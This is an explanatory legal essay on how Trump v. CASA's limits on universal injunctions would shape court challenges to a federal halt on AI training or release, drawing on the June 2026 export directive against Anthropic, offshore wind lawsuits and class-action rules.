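# Legal remedies against a federal AI halt after Trump v. CASA

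## What a federal AI halt would be, and what Trump v. CASA decided

A company that believes a federal order is unlawful can sue the officials who enforce it and ask a judge to stop them. From the 1960s on, and far more often after 2000, federal judges responded to some of these suits by blocking the policy nationwide, which also protected people who had not sued. In *Trump v. CASA, Inc.* (2025), six U.S. Supreme Court justices restricted that practice. The case was about birthright citizenship and did not address AI, but the ruling would still govern much of what AI developers, their customers and the states could get from a court after a federal AI halt. A halt here means an executive order, rule or letter that stops the training, release or use of some AI models, for one firm or for the industry. As of December 2026, no industry-wide halt is known, but one firm experienced something close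 to a halt in June 2026.

### The letter to Anthropic

On 9 June 2026, the AI company Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 for general use and Claude Mythos 5 to a small group of trusted partners for defensive cybersecurity. Both were the same underlying model, but Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards. Three days later, at 5:21 p.m. Eastern time according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the company received a government directive to cut off both models for all foreign nationals inside or outside the United States, including its own foreign employees. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, who sent the directive, required a licence for any such access and threatened civil and criminal penalties, but did not explain why the restriction was necessary, according to News Times' *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026),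 which relayed Bloomberg's reading of the letter.

The order allowed Americans to keep using both models, but Anthropic switched them off for everyone. The company explained in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that the order took effect immediately and Anthropic had no reliable way to check a user's nationality in real time.

Lutnick had used an "is informed" letter, a Commerce Department notice telling one named company that it now needs an export licence for a given item. According to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”*, Commerce has sent such letters fairly regularly to American exporters of chips and chip-making equipment bound for China, and does not publish them. Lutnick's letter was unprecedented in its breadth, because it applied to all foreign nationals, everywhere, for products that had been under no export control the day before.

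Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* sets out the two provisions on which the letter rested. They are 15 C.F.R. § 744.22, part of the Export Administration Regulations (the rules on what American companies may send abroad), and 50 U.S.C. § 4817(b)(1), part of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, which allows "interim controls" on emerging technology essential to national security. The first is an odd fit because it concerns military-intelligence uses by users from a defined set of countries, including Russia, China and Venezuela, whereas the letter would have covered a Canadian tourist in Ohio asking Fable 5 to suggest a restaurant. It is also doubtful whether answering a prompt "exports" anything, since the user never receives the model itself. One litigant had raised this doubt in court by 23 June. Whether the letter was lawful is a separate question from what a court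 could have done about it.

The shutdown ended without a court order. The government had acted on a report from Amazon researchers who had got past some of Fable 5's safeguards. Anthropic spent two weeks in talks with officials, trained a new filter that blocked the reported technique in over 99% of cases, and promised the government earlier access to future models. On 26 June Lutnick wrote again, dropping the licence requirement for Mythos 5 only for organisations on an attached list and for the foreign employees of those organisations and of Anthropic. He reserved the right to change the list "at any time", as quoted in Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). The controls on both models were lifted on 30 June, and Anthropic restored access on 1 July. *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) puts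 the shutdown at two weeks and *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) at about three, while Anthropic's own dates show that Fable 5 was unavailable for nineteen days.

### Three forms of halt, and two things that are not halts

A halt could come as a presidential order, as an agency rule or order covering the whole industry, or as letters to named firms. The form affects which remedies a court can grant. An injunction prohibits particular officials from taking certain actions. Vacatur cancels an agency's rule or decision, so that it has no force against anyone. A plaintiff who wants vacatur therefore needs an agency action to challenge.

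A president usually relies on other officials to carry out an order. President Trump signed the citizenship order in *CASA*, but agencies had to implement it and publish guidance on how they would, and the district judges enjoined the officials who would do so. A president who wanted to stop the training of large AI models would presumably act in a similar way, by directing Commerce or another department to stop it. Until a department acts, challengers may have only the signed order to contest.

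A halt could take the form of an agency rule, a single public text that applies to every firm it covers. The nearest AI example is the Biden administration's "AI diffusion" rule, which would have put model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) on the government's list of export-controlled items. Commerce announced in May 2025 that it would rescind the rule, which restricted exports and would not have stopped anyone from training a model in the United States. If a court cancelled a rule imposing a halt, the rule would no longer apply to any firm.

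An "is informed" letter, by contrast, goes privately to one company, so Commerce could in principle halt five developers with five letters. Cancelling one would not obviously affect the other four, though this is an inference from how the letters work, and no court has ruled on it. A firm might not even know whether its competitors had received one. Just Security notes that these letters are often the forerunners of broader public restrictions. Anthropic argued at the time that applying the same standard to everyone would essentially halt all new releases by frontier developers. The company had every reason to put this strongly, but sending several letters instead of one would take Commerce little extra administrative work.

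The executive order of 2 June 2026, "Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security", told agencies to set up a formal process by August for assessing the cyber capabilities of AI models. Review before release is voluntary, so the order is not a halt. But around the same time the government asked OpenAI to limit its new GPT-5.6 model to vetted partners, and OpenAI released it on 26 June to a short list that the government had approved, according to Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies*. OpenAI called such reviews unsustainable. A company that agrees to such a request has no licence requirement to challenge in court, and any pressure it felt would be much harder to prove than a letter threatening penalties.

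The lawsuit that Public Citizen and other nonprofits brought in San Francisco on 12 November 2026 aims to stop further development of the most advanced models. Claims Journal reported that the suit rests on California's laws against unfair business practices and names OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX's AI division. It is not a federal halt either, because the developers are the defendants and any stop would come from a judge. *CASA* concerns the opposite case, in which the government stops something and someone asks a judge to undo it.

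### How such a case moves through the courts

The parties to a lawsuit are the plaintiff, who sues, and the defendant, who is sued. Everyone else is a nonparty, even if the disputed policy hurts them badly. An injunction orders a party to do something or to stop doing it, and a court can punish disobedience as contempt. To sue in federal court, a plaintiff needs standing, which means an actual or threatened injury of its own that the defendant caused and the court can remedy. A developer forced to switch off a model would have little trouble showing standing, but customers and states would probably find it harder.

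Most suits against federal policies start before a single judge in a district court. A final judgment can take years, so plaintiffs ask at the start for a preliminary injunction, which lasts while the court decides the case. To get one, they must show, among other things, that they are likely to win and that waiting would cause them harm that a later judgment could not repair. The losing side can ask a court of appeals, and then the Supreme Court, for a stay (a suspension of the judge's order) or for the injunction the judge refused.

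Justice Brett Kavanaugh, who joined the majority in *CASA* and also wrote separately, used the phrase "the interim before the interim" for the period, generally weeks, between a district judge's ruling and the Supreme Court's decision on an emergency application. A final answer may take years more. The Fable 5 shutdown lasted nineteen days. A halt of that length could end before the justices considered it, so any relief one district judge ordered in the first week or two might be all that anyone got.

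A universal injunction bars the government from enforcing a policy against anyone, whether or not they sued. People often call these injunctions "nationwide", but the U.S. Supreme Court preferred "universal" because an ordinary injunction also protects the plaintiff throughout the country. If a developer in California won an ordinary injunction against a halt, officials could not enforce the halt against its data centre in Texas either.

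### The citizenship order and the ruling

On 20 January 2025 President Trump signed Executive Order 14160. It directed federal agencies to stop recognising the citizenship of children born in the United States if their mother was in the country unlawfully, or lawfully but only temporarily, and their father was neither a citizen nor a lawful permanent resident. Individuals, organisations and states sued. District judges in Maryland, Washington State and Massachusetts each found the order likely unlawful and barred officials from applying it to anyone in the country. Three courts of appeals refused to suspend those injunctions.

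In an unusually narrow request, the government then asked the Supreme Court to limit the three injunctions to the people and organisations that had sued, without asking it to find the order lawful. The Court therefore decided only a question about remedies. It considered the order itself in a later case, *Trump v. Barbara*.

In a 6–3 decision on 27 June 2025, written by Justice Amy Coney Barrett, the Court held that universal injunctions "likely exceed" the power that Congress has given the federal courts. It suspended the three injunctions, but only to the extent that they were broader than necessary to give complete relief to each plaintiff with standing. It also let the agencies start preparing guidance, and it kept the main provision of the citizenship order from taking effect for another 30 days.

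The Court wrote "likely" because it was ruling on an emergency application, where the test is the applicant's chance of success. A developer's lawyers would be mistaken to rely much on that word. Later in the same opinion, Barrett wrote without qualification that federal courts lack authority to issue such injunctions, and the Congressional Research Service's *Nationwide Injunctions and Universal Judicial Relief One Year After Trump v. CASA* (2026) treats that as the holding.

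### The argument from English equity

Injunctions come from equity, the branch of English law that the Lord Chancellor's court developed for cases where the ordinary courts offered no adequate remedy. The Judiciary Act of 1789 gave the new federal courts jurisdiction over "all suits" in equity, and that statute is still the source of their power to issue injunctions. In *Grupo Mexicano* (1999), the Supreme Court read it to cover only the kinds of remedy that courts of equity traditionally gave at the founding. Barrett applied that test in *CASA*, writing that a modern remedy need not match an old one exactly but must have a founding-era antecedent. The Court decided the case on the ground that the universal injunction has none.

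Barrett relied mostly on the absence of universal injunctions from the historical record. English suits in equity were between particular people, and the remedies typically applied only to them. In 1897, in *Scott v. Donald*, a man whose alcohol state officials had confiscated won an injunction for himself, but the Supreme Court refused to extend it to others in his position. The injunction that some scholars regard as the first universal one dates from 1963, when an appeals court in Washington, D.C., barred the Secretary of Labor from enforcing a decision against any maker of electric motors and generators, not just the firms that had sued. By one count that Barrett cited, courts issued about 127 universal injunctions from 1963 to 2023, 96 of them under the last four presidents of that period.

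Some of the English quotations are weaker evidence than they seem. The treatise and the 1802 case that Barrett cited for the party-specific rule concern whom an injunction can bind, but the dispute in *CASA* was over whom it may protect. Nobody doubted that a court can bind the government when the government is the defendant. On the question of protection, Barrett's argument rests mainly on the long absence of universal injunctions from the records.

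The plaintiffs cited the "bill of peace" as a historical precedent for the universal injunction. It let the Chancellor settle a dispute for a whole group, such as a parson's dispute with the lead miners of his parish, without bringing every member into court. Barrett answered that those groups were small and cohesive, and that the result bound every member, win or lose. If one plaintiff seeking a universal injunction loses, another can try again before a different judge, while the government has to win every time. In her account, the bill of peace survives as the class action, which has its own procedural safeguards, and a universal injunction bypasses them.

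Justice Sonia Sotomayor dissented, joined by Justices Elena Kagan and Ketanji Brown Jackson. She argued that Congress in 1789 adopted equity itself, a system whose purpose was to adapt, and that equity had long helped people who were not in court. Her American examples were taxpayer suits, in which a single taxpayer could sometimes stop the collection of a tax from an entire town, and three Supreme Court cases, *Lewis Publishing* (1913), *Pierce* (1925) and *Barnette* (1943). In *Lewis Publishing*, the justices temporarily blocked enforcement of a federal disclosure law against newspapers that had not sued. She attributed the rarity of universal injunctions against the federal government before the late twentieth century to other obstacles, such as sovereign immunity, the rule that the government cannot be sued without its consent, which barred most such suits until 1976. The majority replied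 that all these examples came too late to show what equity meant in 1789, and that the Court had not discussed whether the broad remedy was proper in any of the three cases.

Sotomayor's most awkward point for the majority concerns *Ex parte Young*, the 1908 case cited as authority for ordinary injunctions against government officials. The English Chancery could not enjoin the Crown or its officers. If every remedy needs an English precedent, then even an injunction protecting a single plaintiff from a federal official looks doubtful, and the majority plainly meant to keep those injunctions. Barrett pointed to an old power to restrain officers from committing torts (civil wrongs) and to a line of nineteenth-century American cases. Sotomayor replied that those American cases are hardly older than the taxpayer suits, which the majority had dismissed as too recent. Her argument seems stronger,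 but it would not help a developer facing a halt, because the judges hearing the case would be bound by the majority's reading.

A developer might not have done well under Sotomayor's dissent either. She conceded that there may be good reasons to withhold universal injunctions in the typical case, when the law is open to reasonable disagreement and nobody faces extraordinary and imminent harm, but she thought the citizenship order was patently unconstitutional. The legality of a halt that the government based on export law and defended on national security grounds would very likely be open to reasonable disagreement. Jackson, in a separate dissent, argued more broadly that courts must be able to order the executive to follow the law towards everyone, regardless of who sued. On her reasoning, the reach of an injunction against a halt would depend much less on the strength of the case.

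### What the Court left open

The majority held that a court may still give the plaintiff complete relief, meaning an injunction that goes as far as needed to cure the plaintiff's own injury, even if others benefit. Barrett's example was a neighbour who plays loud music all night. The court can help the person who sued only by ordering the music turned down, which lets the whole street sleep better, but only that person can enforce the order. She added that complete relief is the most a court may grant, and that plaintiffs are not entitled to it. Justice Clarence Thomas, in a concurrence, wanted to limit injunctions that benefit others to cases where it would be "all but impossible" to help the plaintiff alone. The standard was easy to apply to the parents who had sued, because each needed an order covering only her own child.

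The states' request for relief was harder to resolve. They said the citizenship order would cost them federal money and force them to track the parentage of children who moved in from elsewhere, so an injunction that stopped at their borders would not protect them enough. The government proposed two narrower orders, one confined to the states that had sued and one confined to eligibility for federally funded benefits. The Court chose neither and sent the question back to the lower courts, some of which have since read the standard more broadly than others. The Court also declined to decide whether states may sue at all to assert their residents' rights. Justice Samuel Alito warned that if a state can sue for its residents and win an order covering all of them, universal injunctions will return state by state and undermine the majority's ruling.

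The same footnote left open whether an organisation can obtain relief for members it has not identified in its complaint. That matters to any trade association that might sue over a halt, particularly if some members would rather not reveal their involvement to the government.

The decision left class actions available. Kavanaugh wrote that plaintiffs may seek a preliminary injunction for a statewide, regional or nationwide class. Sotomayor advised the affected parents to file class actions promptly. Alito warned that the decision would have little effect if judges certified nationwide classes loosely.

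If an agency issues the halt, the most valuable question *CASA* left open for challengers may be the one in footnote 10. The Administrative Procedure Act (APA), the 1946 law under which courts review most federal agency action, requires courts to "set aside" unlawful agency action. The Court declined to decide whether those words allow a judge to cancel the action for everyone. *CASA* interprets the Judiciary Act of 1789, so whether a remedy under another statute is available depends on that statute.

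The government had also argued that Article III of the Constitution, which confines federal courts to deciding actual disputes between parties, forbids universal relief. The majority expressed no view on that argument. If it is right, Congress could not restore universal injunctions by statute. Thomas wrote that an attempt to do so would raise serious constitutional questions. Vacatur under the APA might also be open to challenge if the government's argument is right.

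The practical effect of these openings is already partly visible. The Congressional Research Service counted 34 cases in which courts had issued nationwide injunctions against the second Trump administration by the day of the decision. A year later, 14 of those injunctions were still in force. Courts had narrowed only two to the named plaintiffs. In two other cases the plaintiffs had obtained a nationwide class order instead, and in two more the judge had cancelled the agency's action under the APA. Federal courts had also issued nationwide injunctions in 16 new cases, a slower pace than before but still high by historical standards. These counts exclude suits in which a judge had certified a class by the time of the injunction, and cancellations of agency action without an injunction, so the number of federal policies that courts have blocked for everyone since *CASA* is probably higher.

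## Relief limited to the firms that sue

After a halt, a developer would probably first ask a judge for an order protecting itself, which is a remedy *CASA* left available. Lawyers call this a party-specific or plaintiff-protective injunction. It forbids the defendant officials to enforce the halt against the firms that sued, but lets them enforce it against every other firm. That might be all a lab (a company that develops AI models) wants, but a halt may also apply to the companies that rent it machines, supply its chips or buy its services. Whether the lab's injunction can protect those companies depends on what counts as complete relief.

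### What complete relief allows

The rule is older than *CASA*. The U.S. Supreme Court wrote in *Califano v. Yamasaki* (1979) that an injunction should be "no more burdensome to the defendant than necessary" to give the plaintiffs complete relief, and it repeated those words in 2025. In practice, a judge has to identify the plaintiff's own injury and may order no more than is needed to end it.

Some injuries are indivisible, so a court cannot remedy them for the plaintiff without also helping people who never sued. *CASA* gives the example of a neighbour who plays loud music, which cannot be turned down for one house only. A footnote adds racially gerrymandered voting districts, citing *Shaw v. Hunt* (1996). A voter whose district the legislature drew by race can get a lawful district only if the state redraws the map, and the new map applies to every other voter in it.

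An AI halt could cause such an injury if officials made a website take down an open-weight model, whose weights anyone may download. If the developer sued and won, the judge could restore its ability to publish only by letting the page go back up, which would let everyone download the model. A halt on training is different because officials can enforce it against one company and not another.

People who benefit only incidentally from an injunction have a weaker position than the plaintiff. Rule 71 of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure lets a nonparty enforce an order that "grants relief for" it. The majority in *CASA* took this to cover the beneficiaries of a universal injunction, but not neighbours who benefit when someone else wins an order against noise. Those neighbours would have to sue for themselves.

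Lawyers disagree about what to call an order that blocks a whole policy because nothing less would help the plaintiff. *CASA's Complete Relief Paradox* (2025), in the Harvard Law Review, describes the holding as a ban on universal injunctions with an exception for those necessary to complete relief. The majority opinion treats complete relief and universal relief as two different things. In 2026 a federal judge in Washington State blocked parts of an executive order on elections entirely but said the court was "not issuing universal relief". The Congressional Research Service still counted the ruling as a nationwide injunction. The label would presumably matter little to officials whose halt is fully blocked, but it should matter to a developer's lawyers, because an order that a judge describes as universal risks reversal.

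Justice Thomas, joined by Justice Neil Gorsuch, wrote separately to stress that courts may grant no more than complete relief and need not grant even that. He thought some judges had misread earlier cases as requiring it. His counterexample was *Frothingham v. Mellon* (1923), in which a taxpayer challenged a federal spending law. Because money is fungible, an order protecting only her share of the taxes would have achieved nothing. Only a stop to all spending under the law could have cured her injury, and the Court refused to order one.

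The ceiling on relief is settled law because the majority also adopted it. Thomas's "all but impossible" test for orders that benefit others has less authority, and a judge could follow the majority without adopting that test. The majority used those words in its footnote to describe certain injuries, and Thomas turned them into a requirement.

### One lab, its suppliers and its customers

No court has applied the test to an AI halt, so what follows is inferred from *CASA*. Suppose the Commerce Department bars anyone from training a model above a certain size, and bars cloud providers and chip makers from supplying such training. One lab sues and persuades a judge that the order is probably unlawful.

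An injunction that only stops officials from penalising the lab would not let it train, because its cloud provider would still risk penalties for renting it the machines. Complete relief therefore has to cover the provider, but only for its work for this lab. The judge could forbid officials to penalise any company for supplying computing to the plaintiff's training runs. The provider would still be barred from hosting a run for anybody else. Some cloud providers, including Google, also train large models of their own. They could lawfully run their data centres for the plaintiff but could not use the same machines to train their own models.

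The chip supplier is a harder case. If the machines are already installed, the lab can resume training without new chips, and a judge could reasonably leave the supplier out of the injunction. If the planned run needs chips that have not arrived, the lab would have to prove it with contracts and delivery dates, and the injunction might then cover only those deliveries. The majority quoted two remedies scholars, who wrote that a plaintiff who wants a broader order needs a stronger story. Arguing that the lab will eventually want more chips would probably not be enough at the preliminary stage, when the order is supposed to last only until the case is decided.

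An injunction against a halt on training has little need to cover customers, since they have no new model to use yet. If the government stops release or use, the injunction would have to stop officials from penalising customers for using the plaintiff's model, because a lab gains almost nothing from being allowed to sell a model that nobody may use. The injunction would not protect those customers when they use a competitor's model. If the halt applies only to the developer, as with a letter to one named firm, the judge would not need to mention customers, because access could resume once officials could no longer penalise the developer for providing it.

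Even a well-drafted injunction binds officials but does not oblige a nervous cloud provider to rent its machines to the lab. If officials threatened the provider despite the order, the lab could go back to the judge. Whether the provider could do the same would depend on whether the order granted it relief or only benefited it incidentally. The provider could avoid this uncertainty by joining the suit as a plaintiff with its own claim, though it may prefer not to if it has large government contracts.

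### Why a rival lab falls outside

The plaintiff can train its model whether or not a competitor can. Lifting the halt for the competitor would add nothing to the plaintiff's relief, just as protecting other people's children would have added nothing to the mother's relief in *CASA*. I think the test is fairly easy to apply here.

A lab could still argue that it needs the halt lifted for its rivals too. Chip makers and data-centre builders plan for several large buyers, for example, and if only one lab may buy, they may cut back and leave that lab short of supply. This harm is plausible but remote and hard to measure, and the lab would have to show that it would occur while the case was still going on. Thomas's account of *Frothingham* also weighs against the argument, because one of the Court's reasons for turning the taxpayer away was that her interest was "comparatively minute and indeterminable".

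The argument is stronger for a company that builds its product on another lab's model, because complete relief could include letting that lab keep serving the plaintiff. If the halt stops the lab from training its next model, the injury begins to look indivisible, since a lab cannot train part of a model for one customer. But officials could still forbid the lab to release the finished model to anyone else, and few labs would pay for a large training run on those terms.

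An injunction that also covers other firms may be hard for a lab to justify, because the lab may gain if its rivals stay bound by the halt. It could sign up their customers and release its next model first. Thomas, quoting the legal scholar Samuel Bray, described the aim of a remedy as putting the plaintiff "in her rightful position". For a lab, that presumably means competing against rivals who are also free to train. If the rivals stay bound, the lab is better off than that, and a court has no injury to cure. The lab would have little commercial reason to mention this advantage, but government lawyers might cite it as a reason to refuse the injunction altogether, and a judge could consider it when weighing the harm to each side.

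Courts have ruled both ways in business cases since *CASA*. In February 2026 a federal judge in Texas refused to give Vaping Dragon a nationwide injunction against the Food and Drug Administration because the company did not explain why it needed one to get complete relief. In October 2025 a judge in Kentucky blocked a federal rule on personal financial data in a suit brought by Forcht Bank, and the order applied to everyone. In an earlier suit against the administration's tariffs, an appeals court cancelled the nationwide reach of the injunction, but the Supreme Court later held the tariffs unlawful, which ended them for every importer.

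### How often courts narrowed their orders

Courts cut back existing injunctions less often in the first year than *CASA*'s language might suggest. The Congressional Research Service recorded the status of each of its 34 pre-ruling cases as of 27 June 2026.

| Position one year after *CASA* | Cases |
|---|---|
| Nationwide injunction still in force | 14 |
| Injunction cancelled | 5 |
| Case voluntarily dismissed | 5 |
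| Injunction narrowed to the named plaintiffs | 2 |
| Injunction for a nationwide class in force | 2 |
| Injunction for a class suspended by the Supreme Court | 1 |
| Nationwide injunction suspended on appeal | 2 |
| Agency action cancelled under the APA | 2 |
| Policy struck down by the Supreme Court | 1 |

*CASA* explains only a few of these outcomes. One of the five cancellations rested partly on the ruling. Four of the five dismissals came after the government agreed to stop what the plaintiffs had challenged. One of the two suits that ended with a class injunction had asked for a class before the justices ruled.

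New nationwide injunctions fell from 34 in the roughly five months before *CASA* to 16 in the twelve months after it, but the ruling probably doesn't explain the whole drop. President Trump signed 164 executive orders between his inauguration and the ruling and 104 in the year after it, so new injunctions fell from about 21 per hundred orders to about 15. This comparison is crude, because many of the suits concerned agency decisions rather than executive orders, but it suggests a smaller change than the raw numbers do. Almost all the judges who issued the 16 injunctions cited *CASA* and decided that the plaintiffs needed an order that broad.

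The researchers searched a legal database for "nationwide" near "injunction". For the first period, they also checked news reports or litigation trackers. For the second, they added "universal" to the search and reviewed more than 450 decisions citing *CASA*. They counted cases, so a policy that three judges blocked appears three times, and they included temporary restraining orders, which may last only days. They left out injunctions against states or private parties, orders that blocked a policy only in combination with other orders, and orders with limited exceptions made out of deference to other courts. They also left out most class and APA relief.

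The count leaves out ordinary injunctions that protect only the firms that sued, which is its most important omission for a developer. The figures therefore measure what happened to broad orders and cannot show how often companies win narrow ones.

### Twenty-seven servicemembers

One of the two narrowed injunctions came from *Talbott v. United States of America* (D.C. Cir. 2026), a challenge to the ban on transgender people in the military. In March 2025 Judge Ana Reyes, a district judge in Washington, barred the Pentagon from enforcing the ban against anyone. The D.C. Circuit suspended her order before it took effect. On 1 June 2026 it upheld the injunction for plaintiffs already serving, and limited it to them in a single sentence citing *CASA*. The narrowing needed little argument because the Pentagon can keep one soldier in the ranks while discharging another.

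The plaintiffs who wanted to enlist lost their protection. Judge Robert Wilkins thought the policy probably violated their rights too, but voted against them because they could still get full relief after a final judgment. He added that the serving plaintiffs had a record showing they did no harm, whereas a court could only predict how recruits would turn out. The result shows how Thomas's ceiling works in practice, since the would-be recruits had sued and were, in Wilkins's view, likely to win, but got no relief while the case continued. A judge might make a similar distinction in an AI case, letting a lab keep running a model that has been in use for a year while refusing to let it train a new one.

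The plaintiffs won, but the ban stayed in effect because the appeals judges put their decision on hold so that the government could seek further review, according to Michigan Public's *Pentagon policy illegally banned transgender troops from military, appeals court rules* (2026). The Congressional Research Service listed the narrowed injunction as in force that June, but the journalist Chris Geidner reported that the ruling took effect only on 17 November, when the court refused a further delay. By then, twenty months had passed since Reyes ruled for the plaintiffs. Geidner read the narrow scope as an attempt to avoid what happened in a parallel case, *Shilling*, where the Supreme Court suspended a nationwide injunction. If he is right, a lab that seeks relief only for itself may have a better chance of keeping it.

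The order protects 27 people, according to Wolfson's *Federal Court Rejects Trump Administration Bid to Reinstate Transgender Military Ban* (2026). Eight people brought the case, according to News From The States, and others joined later. Thousands of transgender troops remained outside it. On 3 December, Federal News Network's *Trans military ban lawsuit expands to thousands of troops* (2026) reported that a ruling had expanded the suit to thousands of them, and that the next day the justices would consider the government's request to step in.

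Adding plaintiffs one at a time would work well enough for five AI labs, each with lawyers and an obvious injury, though it is a poor way to protect thousands of soldiers. Party-only relief would be much harder on university researchers, small developers and individual customers, who might have to go without a model for months because suing would cost more than the model is worth to them.

### Five wind farms, five lawsuits

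The closest model for firm-by-firm relief is offshore wind. On 22 December 2025 the Interior Department suspended the leases of all five wind farms under construction off the East Coast, saying the turbines might interfere with radar, according to Bloomberg Government's *US Suspends Offshore Wind Leases in New Setback for Industry* (2025). Like a halt on a handful of AI labs, the suspension affected a few well-funded companies at once and was justified on national security grounds. The developers sued separately in three courts, and each asked for the suspension to be lifted for its own project. The National Wildlife Federation (2026), a conservation group that supports the projects, published the dates.

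| Project and developer | Sued | Federal district court | Relief granted | Days from suspension to relief |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Revolution Wind (Ørsted) | 1 January | Washington, D.C. | 12 January, Judge Lamberth | 21 |
| Empire Wind 1 (Equinor) | 2 January | Washington, D.C. | 15 January, Judge Nichols | 24 |
| Coastal Virginia (Dominion) | 23 December | Eastern Virginia | 16 January, Judge Jamar Walker | 25 |
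| Vineyard Wind 1 (Copenhagen Infrastructure Partners and Iberdrola) | 15 January | Massachusetts | 23 January, Judge Murphy | 32 |
| Sunrise Wind (Ørsted) | 6 January | Washington, D.C. | 2 February, Judge Lamberth | 42 |

News reports support four of the five relief dates. GBH (2026) and ENR covered the first two orders. Axios' *Trump administration's offshore wind stoppage hits more legal snags* (2026) covered the Virginia order, and Washington Examiner's *Judge orders restart of New York offshore wind farm* (2026) covered the last. The Vineyard date comes only from the National Wildlife Federation. Judge Murphy stayed the suspension, while the other judges issued injunctions.

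Each court order lifted the suspension for only one project. After Empire Wind won, the stop-work orders stayed in force for Coastal Virginia, Sunrise and Vineyard (WorkBoat, 2026). Judge Royce Lamberth called the suspension "unreasonable" when he released Ørsted's Revolution Wind from it on 12 January. Ørsted's Sunrise Wind was under the same suspension and before the same judge, but it was not released for another three weeks.

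Suing sooner did not always bring relief sooner. Dominion sued the day after the suspension, failed to get a temporary restraining order, and waited 24 days for its injunction. Ørsted had an advantage with Revolution Wind because it already had a case open over an earlier stop-work order, and it won eleven days after adding the new complaint. Vineyard Wind sued last, after two other developers had won, and got a stay in about eight days. The differences could reflect judges' calendars as much as the strength of each case.

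The comparison with AI is imperfect because these companies had half-built physical projects. Empire Wind was more than 60 percent complete, with over $4 billion invested, according to gCaptain, and Judge Carl Nichols accepted that a longer stoppage put it at "existential risk". A lab with a paused training run might find it harder to show harm on that scale. A lab could also lose customers to a rival that restarts three weeks earlier, whereas a wind farm loses little when a neighbouring project does so.

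A short halt could end before a developer wins an order against it. The shortest stoppage among the five projects lasted 21 days, two days longer than Fable 5 was unavailable in June 2026. The developers caused part of the delay, since four of them waited at least ten days before challenging the suspension in court. A lab that sued on the first day and moved as fast as Revolution Wind did after filing would have had its order on about the eleventh day.

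## Class actions and trade association suits

Each wind developer had to win its own case. In a class action, one or a few named plaintiffs sue on behalf of a defined group. If the judge certifies the group as a class, one injunction can protect every member, including companies that never hired a lawyer. *CASA* did not restrict class actions, and within two weeks of the decision a judge in New Hampshire used one to protect the children whom the citizenship order would have affected. AI developers would find this hard to repeat, mainly because there are so few of them. A trade association can sue for several companies without meeting the class action rules, but the resulting order may cover only some of its members.

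### The New Hampshire class

On 10 July 2025, thirteen days after *CASA*, Judge Joseph Laplante blocked the citizenship order in *Barbara v. Trump*. Three people had sued under pseudonyms, two of them through a parent, according to the U.S. District Court for the District of New Hampshire's *Order Granting Preliminary Injunction and Provisional Class Certification* (2025). Consumer Finance Monitor's *Federal Court Issues Order Granting Universal Injunction to a Provisionally Certified Class* (2025) describes the class as everyone born on or after 20 February 2025, or not yet born, whose parents fell into one of the order's two categories. Laplante (2025) set the plaintiffs' bond at one dollar and suspended his injunction for seven days so the government could appeal.

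The judge in *Barbara* left the parents out of the class because their complaint was about the children's citizenship and he doubted that the parents' own harms were similar enough, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Barbara v. Trump*. The Maryland judge in *CASA* later certified a class of children and excluded parents for much the same reason. Every child faced the loss of citizenship, while a parent's claim might depend on whether the family was seeking government benefits. The government appealed the Maryland judge's injunction but not the class certification, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Class Action Lawsuits and Classwide Injunctive Relief* (2026).

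The government took the New Hampshire case straight to the Supreme Court. In its petition, it asked only whether the citizenship order complied with the Constitution and the citizenship statute. On 30 June 2026 the Court ruled against the order. Five justices held that it violated the Fourteenth Amendment, and Justice Kavanaugh would have held only that it violated the statute, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Barbara* (2026). That account covers each opinion and reports no ruling on whether Laplante was right to certify the class.

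The U.S. Supreme Court's (2026) formal judgment affirms the New Hampshire court in one sentence, without qualification. The children therefore kept their protection. But the case is weak authority on class actions because the justices did not need to examine the class. A lab's lawyers could cite it as an example of a class injunction that survived Supreme Court review. Government lawyers could fairly answer that nobody had asked the Court to strike the injunction down.

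### Too few developers

Rule 23(a) of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure sets four conditions for a class. The class must be so numerous that joining every member as a plaintiff would be impracticable (numerosity), and its members must share a question of law or fact (commonality). The named plaintiffs' claims must be typical of the other members' claims (typicality), and the named plaintiffs must represent everyone fairly and adequately (adequacy). The plaintiffs have to prove all four, and the judge must conduct what the Supreme Court calls a "rigorous analysis" of whether they have.

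The citizenship cases easily met the numerosity requirement, since the order would have affected hundreds of thousands of babies a year. A class of frontier developers would probably fail it. The rule sets no minimum, but courts generally accept a class of more than forty. Public Citizen's suit named five developers. Adding Amazon, Microsoft, Nvidia and the best-funded start-ups might bring the American total to about fifteen. In *General Telephone v. EEOC* (1980), the Supreme Court remarked that fifteen would be too few, judging by the classes that courts had refused to certify.

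Two appeals about drug prices are closer to the situation of AI companies, because the class members were mostly businesses that could afford to sue. In *In re Modafinil* (2016), the Third Circuit sent back a ruling that certified a class of 22 companies that had bought a drug for sleep disorders. It told judges to be "particularly rigorous" with classes of fewer than forty, and to consider whether the members had the money and the motive to join one lawsuit as ordinary plaintiffs. In *In re Zetia* (2021), the Fourth Circuit sent back a ruling that certified a class of 35 drug buyers, because the trial judge had compared a class action with many separate suits instead of considering whether everyone could join a single suit. Five or fifteen AI labs could easily join a single suit, since they know who the others are and each would have a great deal of money at stake.

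Courts have accepted classes this small, mostly in civil rights cases. The Fourth Circuit found eighteen Black doctors enough in a suit against a Virginia hospital in 1967, and the Eighth Circuit accepted twenty Black teachers in Arkansas in 1971. Those plaintiffs sought injunctions, and the *Modafinil* court listed the type of relief sought as a relevant factor. Labs might add that they are afraid to sue a government that buys their products and licenses their exports. A judge might take that seriously from a start-up, but probably less so from Google. The wind developers also sued even though the Interior Department controlled their leases.

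### One rule or five letters

Commonality would be much easier to show if the Commerce Department published one rule for the industry, because the question of whether Commerce had the power to issue it would have the same answer for every class member. The Supreme Court required such a question in *Wal-Mart v. Dukes* (2011), one whose answer would resolve a central issue for every member "in one stroke". The women suing Wal-Mart failed because the company left pay and promotion to local managers, so no single policy explained what had happened to each of them.

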